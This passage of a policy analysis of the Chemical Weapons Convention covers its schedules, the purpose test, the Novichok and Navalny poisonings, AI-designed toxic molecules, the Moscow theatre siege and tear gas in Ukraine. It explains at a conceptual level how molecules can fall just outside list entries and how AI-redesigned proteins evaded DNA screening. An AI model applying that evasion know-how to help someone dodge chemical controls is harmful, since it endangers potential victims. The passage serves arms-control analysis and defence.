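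The other is the definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which a state must declare, close and then destroy or, with permission, convert. The definition covers equipment and buildings designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. For these plants, the chemical's listing is enough to meet the definition, apart from exceptions such as the small permitted facilities. The definition also covers plants for unlisted weapon chemicals with little or no lawful use in the country, so a state cannot keep a nerve agent factory merely because the agent is too new to be on Schedule 1.

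### How states change the schedules

Amending the convention itself is hard. A third of the members must support holding a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments* sets out:

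1. Any member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who promptly passes it to all the others.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences and inform the members.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving it to recommend that members adopt or reject it.
4. Members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If nobody does, it stands.
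5. If anyone objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus first, and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority.
6. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the council or the Conference sets a different period.

Members do not have to ratify a change to the schedules, and a single objection delays it without blocking it. An unopposed change takes about a year at most if the first two time limits run at the same time. The first change, which added the Novichok nerve agents and some others after the Salisbury poisoning, took more than 19 months from the first proposal, according to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*. Russia had objected, so the decision had to wait for the Conference in November 2019.

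The procedure can also loosen a rule. Laboratories use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, in kits that test for shellfish poisoning. The rules originally required 30 days' notice before any shipment abroad. They now allow notice as late as the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of five milligrams or less.

### Who is responsible for everything else

Article VI divides enforcement between national governments and international inspectors. Its second paragraph, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, requires each state to restrict all toxic chemicals, listed or not, to permitted purposes. It also requires states to open a much smaller group, the listed chemicals and certain plants, to international inspection. Each government is responsible for applying the purpose test to everything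 else, in practice through its National Authority, the office every member must set up to deal with the OPCW.

In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task force, whose findings Pearson reproduces, identified 21 industrial chemicals as high hazards because they are toxic to breathe and available in large quantities. Only three of them, phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and phosphorus trichloride, are on the schedules. Chlorine and ammonia are among the other 18.

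Perry Robinson warned about this arrangement in his evidence to Parliament in 2000. He described the OPCW's staff as "sighted only towards" the 29 chemicals and 14 families then on the lists, which left the National Authorities with a duty he called "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty". He feared that a crisis would show the OPCW to be like the International Atomic Energy Agency before the 1991 Gulf War, whose inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. He thought the British authority was making a real effort and that no other country matched it, but even the British report for 1998 did not expressly mention the purpose test.

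Perry Robinson also saw why governments might neglect the duty. It was neither easy nor cheap, and the danger did not seem immediate. The OPCW's scientific advisers defended the division itself in 2003, arguing that some harmful chemicals would always fall outside the line wherever states drew it, and that some risk had to be accepted to keep inspections "acceptable, feasible, and affordable". This is a fair defence of a short list, but it assumes that governments are checking the chemicals outside the line, and Perry Robinson's complaint was that most were not.

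Pearson found little improvement in 2006. He wrote that analysts had long recognised the importance of the purpose test but that "relatively little attention" had gone into how to apply it. His evidence of progress came mainly from Britain, where the National Authority had begun to discuss the test in its annual reports, held a meeting on chemical regulation in general and run a seminar for industry and academics. If Britain was the leading example, other countries had probably done very little.

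Pearson proposed that authorities borrow data from safety regulators, who already collected information on which toxic chemicals companies made and in what amounts. European rules required toxicity data for new chemicals from 10 kilograms a year, and an international programme was assessing existing chemicals made in quantities above 1,000 tonnes. He reckoned that a single chemical attack took about one tonne and a militarily significant capability took 300 tonnes or more, so these records would cover many of the amounts that mattered. An authority could pick out the toxic gases and volatile liquids and require secure storage for them.

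The proposal is cheap and sensible, but an authority would learn only what a company makes, how much, and sometimes what for. It would not learn that an army had taken a single drum of chlorine from a waterworks. Pearson himself accepted that a new poison that was never sold might never appear in the records.

### What governments have done since

The best-documented change since then is in national law. Sims (2003) reported in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* that only 42 members, or 28%, had laws covering all the key areas. Of 86 states that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law to enforce any of the convention's basic prohibitions. Sims insisted that national laws must cover unlisted chemicals, because otherwise police could not prosecute someone who turned one into a weapon. He also wanted the laws to bind ministers, soldiers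 and government scientists, as Britain's Chemical Weapons Act does, because governments had built most chemical arsenals.

Member states agreed on an action plan in October 2003, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). Ten years later they adopted new criteria for judging national laws. One criterion is a control regime for "scheduled and toxic chemicals", so a law that covers only the listed chemicals should no longer pass. By July 2025, 130 of the 193 members (67%) had laws that met all the basic criteria, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 met some of them, and 27 had either passed no law or not reported one.

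Because the criteria changed, the rise from 28% to 67% is only a rough measure of progress. The figures also rely on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the status of the others unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied.

The OPCW helps governments draft these laws. It was also preparing a collection of good practice on chemical security, due by 2026, which would address some of what the schedules leave out. OPCW (2026) describes joint work on national laws, chemical security and border controls with the experts who assist the United Nations committee on Security Council Resolution 1540. That resolution requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups.

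There is much less evidence that governments apply the purpose test day to day, and the British system suggests why. A laboratory that wants to hold a Schedule 1 chemical must apply for a licence, stating its reason and the amount. Officials check that the type and quantity fit the purpose, then visit the site with defence scientists. The licence sets a maximum quantity, and the laboratory must keep records for inspection. The types-and-quantities test works here because the laboratory knows from the list that it has to apply.

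Nothing similar prompts a buyer of chlorine to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Act makes it a crime to turn any toxic chemical into a weapon, but according to the British guidance, the authority's main tasks are declarations, OPCW inspections, Schedule 1 licences and trade licences. A state can also meet all seven of the OPCW's basic criteria without an official ever asking a chlorine buyer what the gas is for, because the criteria concern laws and institutions.

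## How new chemicals get around a list

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Four months later the same chemical killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, who had come into contact with a discarded container of it. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. It blocks an enzyme that the body needs to switch off nerve signals, as other nerve agents do, but it was not on any of the three schedules.

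Books and scientific papers had discussed Novichoks for years, and the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) by Alexander Kelle, who worked at the OPCW during these events. The advisers could confirm nothing, because publications gave several contradictory structures for the molecules and nobody had published experimental data for most of them. A schedule entry has to describe a molecule, and the advisers had no confirmed one to describe. A government that knew more from its own intelligence could have proposed an entry at any time after 1997, but none did.

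Because Novichoks were not on the schedules, a laboratory could make one without declaring it to the OPCW, and inspectors looking for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals had no reason to look for it. Listing them probably would not have prevented the attack, though, since a government running a secret assassination programme would be unlikely to declare its poison just because it was on a schedule.

The purpose test in Article II covered the agent anyway. It was a toxic chemical, and poisoning a man in an English city is not a permitted purpose, so it was a chemical weapon regardless of its name. An OPCW team collected blood and environmental samples, and independent laboratories found the same chemical that Britain had reported. Some accounts, such as Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, describe this as the OPCW confirming the use of Novichok, but Kelle points out that the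 OPCW's report never used that name and identified the substance only as a toxic chemical.

Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. That accusation also relied on the broad definition, because members must declare unlisted chemical weapons as well as listed ones. Russia called the accusations "unfounded" and suggested that Britain use the convention's procedure for clarifying doubts between members. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have ordered the attack. Russia has always denied involvement.

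### Four new entries

In April 2018 Guatemala became the first member to raise the possibility of changing the schedules. Russia soon recommended that the OPCW's Director-General draft a change, although only a member state can formally propose one.

Two rival proposals followed, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands in October 2018 and a package of five elements from Russia in November. The Executive Council accepted the first and rejected the second, largely because the OPCW's staff judged that one of the five elements did not belong on Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the full membership. Russia revised its package, and in November 2019 the members adopted both proposals together. According to Kimball, Russia changed its position once the others had accepted its proposal to list other types of chemical.

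The two proposals led to four new entries on Schedule 1, which came into force in June 2020. Members could not agree to merge the proposals into one text, so the OPCW's staff had to consolidate them afterwards. The content of the list therefore depended partly on bargaining, but the Salisbury poison's status as a weapon did not, because the treaty's purpose test already covered it.

The listing did change what honest holders had to do. The OPCW sent members guidance for four situations, depending on whether a state had already declared a Schedule 1 facility and whether that facility worked with the new chemicals. It also added measurements of some of the new chemicals to the reference database that its laboratories use to identify samples. Kelle infers from this that some members work with these chemicals, though he could not tell how many.

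### An agent between two entries

On 20 August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill on a flight over Siberia. He was later treated in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. An OPCW team watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples on 6 September, and two laboratories analysed them.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) found that Navalny had been exposed to a chemical that blocks the same enzyme as other nerve agents. The traces in his body had "similar structural characteristics" to chemicals in two of the four new entries, but the agent itself was not on the schedules. According to Kelle, its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. It was something like a red circle when the list covers only red squares and blue circles.

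Nothing in the public record shows that the poisoners deliberately chose a molecule just outside the list. The agent may have come from the same Soviet research as the listed ones, and may have existed long before anyone drafted the entries. Choosing an unlisted agent would have brought them little legal benefit, because Germany could still turn to the OPCW, as Britain had done. For the second time in three years, however, the list did not cover the agent used, so it did not require anyone holding that agent to declare it.

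Kelle concluded that lists are a limited way to put a general ban into practice. He recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the purpose test at their review conference in May 2023. He also asked whether they were willing to develop new tools for chemical attacks on individuals, since they had built much of the inspection system with armies and stockpiles in mind. The conference ended without an agreed final report.

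### A frog toxin

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, on 14 February 2026, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that analyses of samples from his body had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine. Their announcement is the FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026). (The FCDO is the British foreign ministry.)

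Epibatidine is a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The five governments judged poisoning "highly likely" to have caused Navalny's death, given epibatidine's toxicity and the reported symptoms. They argued that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because he died in its custody. They accused Russia of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, and wrote to the OPCW's Director-General the same day.

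Russia claimed that Navalny died of natural causes and denies being behind his death. The five governments based their February announcement on their own analyses, whereas in 2018 and 2020 the OPCW's designated laboratories had also tested samples. Their finding that the toxin was present is strong evidence, but it came from governments already in dispute with Russia. Their conclusion that the Russian state administered it also depends on an inference from where Navalny was held.

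The schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Epibatidine is nothing like a Novichok, so even a much wider set of Novichok entries would not have covered it. The purpose test covered it under both treaties. It is a toxin under the biological convention, whether extracted from a frog or made in a laboratory, and a toxic chemical under the chemical convention.

The types-and-quantities test would have been much less help before the death. Pharmacologists have studied epibatidine as a possible painkiller, so a research institute could plausibly hold a small sample, and a small amount is enough to kill one prisoner. An inspector who found the sample would have learned very little from its size, and would have had to ask what the institute was working on and for whom.

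The European Union sanctioned six Russians over Navalny's poisoning and death (Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян*). On 6 July 2026 Britain sanctioned two Russian research institutes and senior staff (The Jerusalem Post, *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*). The British government said those it sanctioned had been involved in developing both the Novichok agent and epibatidine. Neither set of sanctions required the poison to be on a schedule. But individual governments and the EU imposed them after a death, and they do not give OPCW inspectors access to the institutes.

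### Listing families instead of single molecules

One of the four entries added in 2019 names a single molecule. This is the narrowest kind of entry, because a chemist can avoid it by changing almost any part of the molecule. After the first attack on Navalny, the chemist Stefano Costanzi and the arms control scholar Gregory Koblentz proposed adding whole families of Novichoks that share a particular chemical branch. The agent used in that attack appears to have had that branch.

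After Salisbury, the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, had added some Novichok ingredients to its list, but named them one by one. Costanzi and Koblentz also wanted both the group and the convention to list ingredients by family, so that a buyer could not escape the controls by ordering a close chemical relative of a listed ingredient.

A family entry can cover many molecules at once. Suppose an entry describes a fixed core with three places where a chemist can attach a side group, and allows four groups at the first place and ten at each of the others. That entry covers 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 molecules. If the list named each one separately, any molecule the diplomats forgot would be left uncovered.

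An entry that lists a family of chemicals still leaves out similar molecules. Suppose it allows 4 groups at the first place on the molecule and 10 at each of the other two, which covers 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 molecules. A chemist who attaches an eleventh group at the second place has made a molecule outside the entry. The drafters can respond by allowing 20 groups at each of the last two places, but the entry then covers 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600 molecules, four times as many. Chemists may never have made most of these molecules, so nobody knows how many are deadly, how many are harmless and how many might make good medicines.

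A broad entry on Schedule 1 could hinder useful work, because the schedule's strict limits would apply to all 1,600 molecules, including any that turned out to make a good pesticide or medicine. In August 2019, the United States government asked companies how the proposed additions would affect legitimate commercial work.

Broad entries cause fewer problems on Schedule 2, which allows commercial use. In 2016 scientists at an OPCW-designated laboratory published measurements of a molecule resembling some of the suspected Novichoks. According to Kelle, it already fell within a Schedule 2 entry that defines a very large family by a single chemical feature. The entry also covers some flame retardants. So the drafters had in effect listed a few Novichok-like molecules without knowing much about them, but under lighter rules.

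The schedules are also public, so an accurate description of a new family of poisons shows would-be poisoners which molecules governments are worried about. The OPCW kept the details of the chemical traces found in Navalny's samples in a classified report. A published entry that fully described his poison would have to reveal some of those details.

The proposal is still a good one. The agent used on Navalny was a close relative of listed chemicals, and a sensibly drawn family entry would have included it. But a family entry extends a list only to relatives of poisons the drafters already know, and it would not have helped with epibatidine.

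### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

AI makes it easier to find poisons that no drafter has thought of. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration, in which a company used its drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents. Others were new, and the model predicted that some of these would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

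Comparing the 40,000 molecules with the 47 entries on the three schedules is misleading, because some entries cover whole families of chemicals and many of the molecules may fall within them. The known nerve agents among the 40,000 certainly resemble listed chemicals. The company also made none of the molecules, and a computer can propose one that is unstable, impossible to make or far less toxic than predicted. In 2022 the hard part of making a chemical weapon was still the chemistry, which takes skill, equipment and ingredients.

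The law is less clear about molecules that exist only on a computer. Article II defines chemical weapons as actual chemicals and devices, so a file of structures is not a weapon. But the convention also bans developing chemical weapons, and a government that ran such a search to choose a new nerve agent would probably have begun to do so. The company had not, because it wanted to warn people about the danger. Both searches could produce the same file and differ only in purpose, which a schedule cannot capture because it describes molecules.

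Since then AI has spread from choosing molecules to the later steps. In 2025 an OPCW working group of 15 specialists, drawn from its scientific advisers, universities and industry, studied the subject. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that AI tools now help plan how to make a molecule, a task that once depended heavily on the experience of skilled chemists. Some suppliers offer these tools with little or no check on who is using them. Newer systems can pursue a broad goal over a long period, coordinating design, evaluation and improvement with little human guidance.

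Some laboratory work is now also done remotely. A cloud laboratory is a highly automated facility that runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The group cited a count of 15 organisations that run them. A customer can in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without handling the ingredients or operating the equipment, so authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and glassware may see only part of the activity.

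The group described automated laboratories as still mostly confined to advanced research, and it did not conclude that anyone can now order a nerve agent. It also noted that the laboratories' operators can keep detailed digital records, which could make misuse easier to trace. But the 2022 study can no longer be dismissed by arguing that a list of molecules is useless without an expert chemist.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

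Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. Their software compares each genetic sequence a customer orders with a list of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and a person examines any order that looks too similar to one of them. Because the software does not need an exact match, it works rather like an entry on the schedules that covers a family of chemicals.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published a test of this screening in *Science*. They used publicly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, including toxins, so that the genetic sequences changed but the proteins might still work the same way. The screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix. The updated software caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned versions that the researchers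 judged most likely to still work.

The fix was a real success and came much faster than a treaty amendment, but it has limits. The researchers used computers to estimate which redesigned proteins would still work, without making them, so nobody knows how many of the 3% that the software still misses would be dangerous. The fix was also tested only against certain design tools, and its makers will have to update it as the tools improve. If the software is the only check, even a small gap may be enough for a malicious buyer. DNA companies are therefore also encouraged to find out who the customer is and what the order is for, which is a modest version of a purpose test.

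### What the OPCW's working group recommended

The OPCW working group estimated that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons might be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". It also warned of "blind spots" in inspections, because AI might find ways to make a known weapon from ingredients that are not on any schedule.

Its main answer was for the OPCW to use the same technology first. The organisation could map molecules similar to known chemical weapons, predict which are dangerous, and look for unlisted ingredients that deserve attention. It could also predict how a new agent would appear to laboratory instruments, so that inspectors could recognise it even if no one had yet made a sample for comparison. These predictions might also identify candidates for changes to the schedules.

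Such a map would have been useful in 2018, when the advisers had contradictory structures and almost no data. There is still very little public information about the chemicals covered by the four entries added in 2019. But the map would also show which chemicals are likely to make effective poisons, so the OPCW would have to guard it as carefully as it guards the details of Navalny's samples. It would be least useful for a case like epibatidine, which is not near any known chemical weapon.

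None of the group's sixteen recommendations mentions the purpose test by name, but its advice on spotting misuse comes close to one. The warning signs it identified include requests to design highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose" and rapid work on new ingredients that has no clear commercial or research justification. The group recommended that the OPCW turn such signs into a list that national authorities could use, and keep it up to date. Because the list would describe conduct, it could cover a request about a molecule that no government has heard of.

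The OPCW has no authority to regulate AI, so the group also looked at what suppliers could do. One measure is a filter that blocks attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals. A filter built only from the schedules would have let through both the agent used on Navalny in 2020 and epibatidine. A filter that blocked every molecule predicted to be toxic would obstruct the people who design medicines and pesticides, many of whom need to know which molecules are poisonous to avoid them.

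Suppliers of advanced tools could also check users' identity and, where appropriate, their stated affiliation and purpose before giving them access. These checks can distinguish a medicinal chemist from someone trying to make a poison, which a list of molecules cannot do. But users can lie about their purpose, so suppliers would also have to look for conduct that is harder to explain away, such as repeated high-risk requests or sensitive work done through anonymous accounts.

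## How states get around a purpose test

A government that wants to get around a purpose test has to claim a permitted purpose, because changing the molecule does not help. Governments accused of making biological weapons often call the work defensive research. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits four purposes, and the longest dispute has been over "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

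### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, special forces pumped an aerosol into the building, stormed it and shot the unconscious hostage-takers. At least 129 hostages died during the rescue or shortly afterwards. *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties*, by Riches, Read and colleagues, attributes 125 of the deaths to a combination of the aerosol and inadequate medical care.

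Doctors had to treat the survivors without knowing what they had inhaled, because the government would not tell them. Foreign embassies asked and got no answer. On 30 October the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the aerosol was a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that hospitals use as an anaesthetic. He called it a non-lethal medical preparation and said the troops had used nothing that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits.

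The claim had some basis, because fentanyl and related drugs were not on the schedules, and freeing hostages from gunmen in one's own capital is law enforcement by almost any definition. The remaining question was whether the type and quantity of the drug suited that purpose.

Some of the evidence came from Riches and colleagues at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory. They found traces of two fentanyls, carfentanil and remifentanil, on one survivor's shirt, and a probable breakdown product of carfentanil in another survivor's urine. Vets use carfentanil to sedate very large animals.

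The delivery method counted against Russia even more than the drug did. An anaesthetist measures each patient's dose and watches their breathing, but the ventilation system gave people in the hall different doses depending on where they sat and how soon somebody carried them out. The two British survivors whose clothes the chemists tested had been near an exit, which seems to have been a major reason they lived.

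The secrecy is weaker evidence, because a security service may also conceal its methods when its purpose is lawful. Still, police have good reason to hide their plans before an assault, but much less reason to hide the name of a drug from hospitals afterwards. The chemists took the use of the aerosol as confirmation that the Russian military was interested in such agents.

None of this settled whether the aerosol was a chemical weapon. The European Court of Human Rights examined the operation in detail, but under the right to life, not the convention. According to the Court's *Important Cases Against Russia before the European Court*, the judges accepted that the gas was "probably not intended to kill" but thought it "potentially fatal for a weakened person". In December 2011 they ruled that Russia had been entitled to use the gas but had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the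 rescue badly (The Moscow Times, 2011).

### The word "including"

Much of the legal argument is about the word "including". If riot control is only one example of law enforcement, police may use other toxic chemicals, provided the types and quantities suit that purpose. Countries that execute prisoners by lethal injection need this reading, because none of the other permitted purposes would cover the drugs. The stricter reading is that police may use only riot control agents, such as tear gas. Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their own laws impose this limit, and the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) cites their declarations with approval.

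The looser reading fits the words better, but it would let a state prepare for war in the open. The state could develop a knock-out aerosol, fill grenades with it, train troops to throw them, and call it all police equipment. The United States has long suspected some countries of doing this, according to a State Department statement quoted by LatestLY. Russia had its own suspicions, and its 2021 paper cites a Pennsylvania State University study that assessed 32 drugs as possible "calmatives" for non-lethal weapons.

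Switzerland raised the problem at the convention's review conference in 2008, and Australia and the United States later joined its campaign, according to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. They asked the members to rule out one particular use, without trying to settle what "including" means.

The OPCW's members decided on 1 December 2021 that the aerosolised use of drugs that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord, such as fentanyl, is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). They relied on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had warned that such drugs can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and it has to work fast, so a dose that knocks out a gunman at the back of a hall within seconds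 may kill a child beside the vent.

This approach makes the exception easier to enforce because it depends on how a drug is delivered as well as on intent. A police force could misstate its plans for a drug, but it would struggle to justify loading the drug into a grenade. The members did not restrict medical and other permitted uses of the same drugs.

### The vote and the objections

OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, while India, Pakistan, South Africa and Indonesia abstained. The 85 states in favour made up only 44% of the 193 members. Some abstaining states told the conference that they disliked the process rather than the substance, or that they regretted the OPCW's drift from consensus towards voting.

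Russia's main complaint was that the decision did not list the drugs it covered. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2021), the Russian envoy asked whether anyone could name them, or even say roughly how many there were. Two days after the vote he put the number at about 10,000, TASS reported. But the same complaint applies to Article II, which covers toxic chemicals without listing them. Shulgin also argued that these drugs fall into none of the convention's categories of chemical weapon, partly because the schedules do not name them. The schedules do not define chemical weapons, and his argument contradicts the paper Russia had circulated six days earlier, which accepted that incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals under Article II.

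The Russian paper makes a better point about vagueness, arguing that almost anything that affects the body also involves the central nervous system, since sensory nerves lead there. The advisers answer that tear gas mainly irritates the eyes and airways, whereas fentanyl acts primarily on the brain. This distinction handles the common cases, but states could still disagree about a new drug that did some of both.

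Shulgin also predicted trouble for medicine and trade, because doctors give some painkillers as aerosols and exporters might need new licences. The decision covers only law enforcement, so it does not restrict medical use. Exporters might face extra paperwork, but the burden would be modest.

The hardest objection to answer is that the members amended the convention by a vote, when any one of the ten opponents could have blocked a formal amendment. Dando (2020) quotes an earlier US statement that the decision would add no new obligations. Whether that is right depends on the word "including" in the exception. If the exception never covered airborne anaesthetics, the members only clarified it, but if it did, ten states lost a right they had voted to keep. The types-and-quantities clause supports the majority's reading, because a drug that can kill hostages is poorly suited to rescuing them.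 Even so, Russia and Iran dissociated themselves from the decision, and Russia can still claim the exception.

Russia also argued that no treaty defines "law enforcement" and that each state may therefore define it for itself. If other members accepted this, a government could use the exception for almost any operation on its own territory by calling it law enforcement.

Narrowing an exception can also create a new gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported the decision but warned, in a statement quoted by Jakob, against concluding that other toxic chemicals are acceptable as police weapons if they act elsewhere in the body or are not aerosols. A government might argue that because the members banned only the aerosol, they permitted delivering the chemical by dart. Lists have the same weakness, because banning one thing makes similar unlisted things look lawful.

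If the decision had existed in 2002, it probably would not have stopped the assault. Armed men with explosives were holding more than 800 hostages, and the commanders would have had to weigh breaching an OPCW understanding against a massacre. The decision might have made a difference earlier, because choosing the drugs, producing them and working out how to spread them would have been harder to defend as police work.

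There would still have been other explanations for holding the drugs, however. Porton Down made carfentanil and remifentanil so that its chemists could recognise them in samples. This was protective work with tiny amounts, but the molecules were the same ones used in the theatre.

### Tear gas in the trenches

Police in many countries use CS, the most common tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars armies from using it "as a method of warfare", which may seem odd for a chemical that police can lawfully use on crowds.

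One reason is the confusion the Special Committee feared in 1932. Commanders who mistake tear gas for a deadlier gas may reply with one. Tear gas can also make other weapons deadlier, because it drives people out of cover and into gunfire. Police facing a crowd don't normally have to fear chemical retaliation, and the people they are dispersing can usually leave. Riot control agents are still dangerous in crowded indoor spaces. Russia's 2021 paper cites a case in which pepper spray, used to stop a fight in a packed nightclub, led to a panic that killed 19 people.

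Ukraine asked the OPCW for help after an incident on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. It handed over a grenade shell and two soil samples from a front-line trench. According to OPCW (2024), two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the visiting team confirmed the samples' chain of custody was unbroken but did not try to identify the source of the gas.

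Two more cases followed in the same region. In the second, OPCW (2025) reports CS in grenades from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position, and in soil and plants where the grenades had first landed. In the third, an incident near Mariivka on 28 February 2025, laboratories again found CS or related chemicals in samples that included grenade casings and parts of a small drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *“Lilac” CS gas, outlawed since 1925, is now Russia's silent weapon*.

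In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published a further report on the Illinka attack, covering an investigation that Ukraine had carried out itself with OPCW assistance. The investigation is the first to link the gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a tear gas grenade dropping onto Ukrainian troops. Ukraine alleges about 14,000 similar incidents during the war, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical attention.

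Russia's envoy replied that the report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). The OPCW considered that Ukraine handled the evidence to OPCW standards. That supports the integrity of the samples and files, but it is not a finding that Russia carried out the attack. In a 2024 document circulated at the United Nations, Russia also accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and riot control agents. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop.

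The place of use settles the question of purpose here. Police use CS to control riots, but there are none in a front-line trench, so whoever dropped the grenades was using it as a method of warfare. Because no permitted purpose is plausible, the two governments are arguing about who did it. Before the attack, the quantity of CS a state held would have revealed little about how it would be used, because a state may lawfully keep large stocks for its police, and the same grenades can be used in a trench.

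The schedules can help with some other gases. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking gas used in the First World War, and Russia denied it. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so no government could defend it as a riot control agent, even in domestic policing.

The convention does not define "method of warfare", which leaves room for dispute in other cases. A 1975 US executive order allows troops, with the president's approval, to use riot control agents in war for defensive purposes that save lives. Its examples include controlling rioting prisoners of war and dealing with an enemy who hides behind civilians. Guarding a prison camp resembles policing, but the second example happens in battle. A flat ban on military use in a war zone would settle the dispute, but it would leave camp guards with batons and rifles. It would have made no difference at Illinka,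 because the existing wording was already clear there.

### Syria's factories and laboratories

States can easily claim an industrial purpose because many weapon ingredients also have civilian uses. In July 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported hundreds of tonnes of dimethyl phosphite and trimethyl phosphite to Syria in the 1980s. Manufacturers use both chemicals to make plastics and medicines, but British officials thought Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents, including sarin. The quantities were consistent with industrial use, so testing a claim of industrial purpose would have required tracing the chemicals to where they were used. The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors did not yet exist.

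Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors then spent years questioning the declaration. Syria said that one of the declared production sites had never produced weapons. In 2020 the OPCW's Director-General reported that evidence from the site indicated nerve agents had been produced there, put into weapons, or both. His staff asked Syria to declare the exact types and quantities, but Syria did not do so to their satisfaction.

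Here Syria denied that any production had taken place, rather than claiming a permitted purpose. That is safer for a government that controls the records, because a claim about fertiliser or medicine would have given inspectors something to check, such as a customer or a production line.

States could more easily offer innocent explanations for laboratories. In 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus. It belonged to the same broad family as some flame retardants, so its presence alone did not prove weapons work. The OPCW's staff found Syria's explanations insufficient and kept the question open.

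Earlier, in May 2015, diplomats disclosed that inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site that Syria had not declared. Both are on Schedule 1, so once Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, making them at an undeclared site was a breach, even if the scientists really were making them to test masks and antidotes, as Syria could have claimed.

Traces left over from before 2013 are harder to judge. A new member must declare laboratories that it used "primarily" for developing chemical weapons, so a government can evade the requirement by saying that a laboratory mainly tested gas masks and only occasionally did anything else. A few traces on a bench will not show which work was the main one. A narrower exception would probably have helped. If new members had been required to declare every laboratory that had ever made a Schedule 1 chemical, for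 any reason, the traces alone would have shown that a laboratory had been left out.

Narrowing the industrial exception in the same way would do much more harm, because it would burden every maker of plastics and medicines. Better wording also would not have given inspectors the records and witnesses they lacked in Syria. By late 2024 they had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved seven. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and in March 2025 the new authorities began taking OPCW teams to sites the old government had never declared.

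## A purpose test without a list: the Biological Weapons Convention in practice

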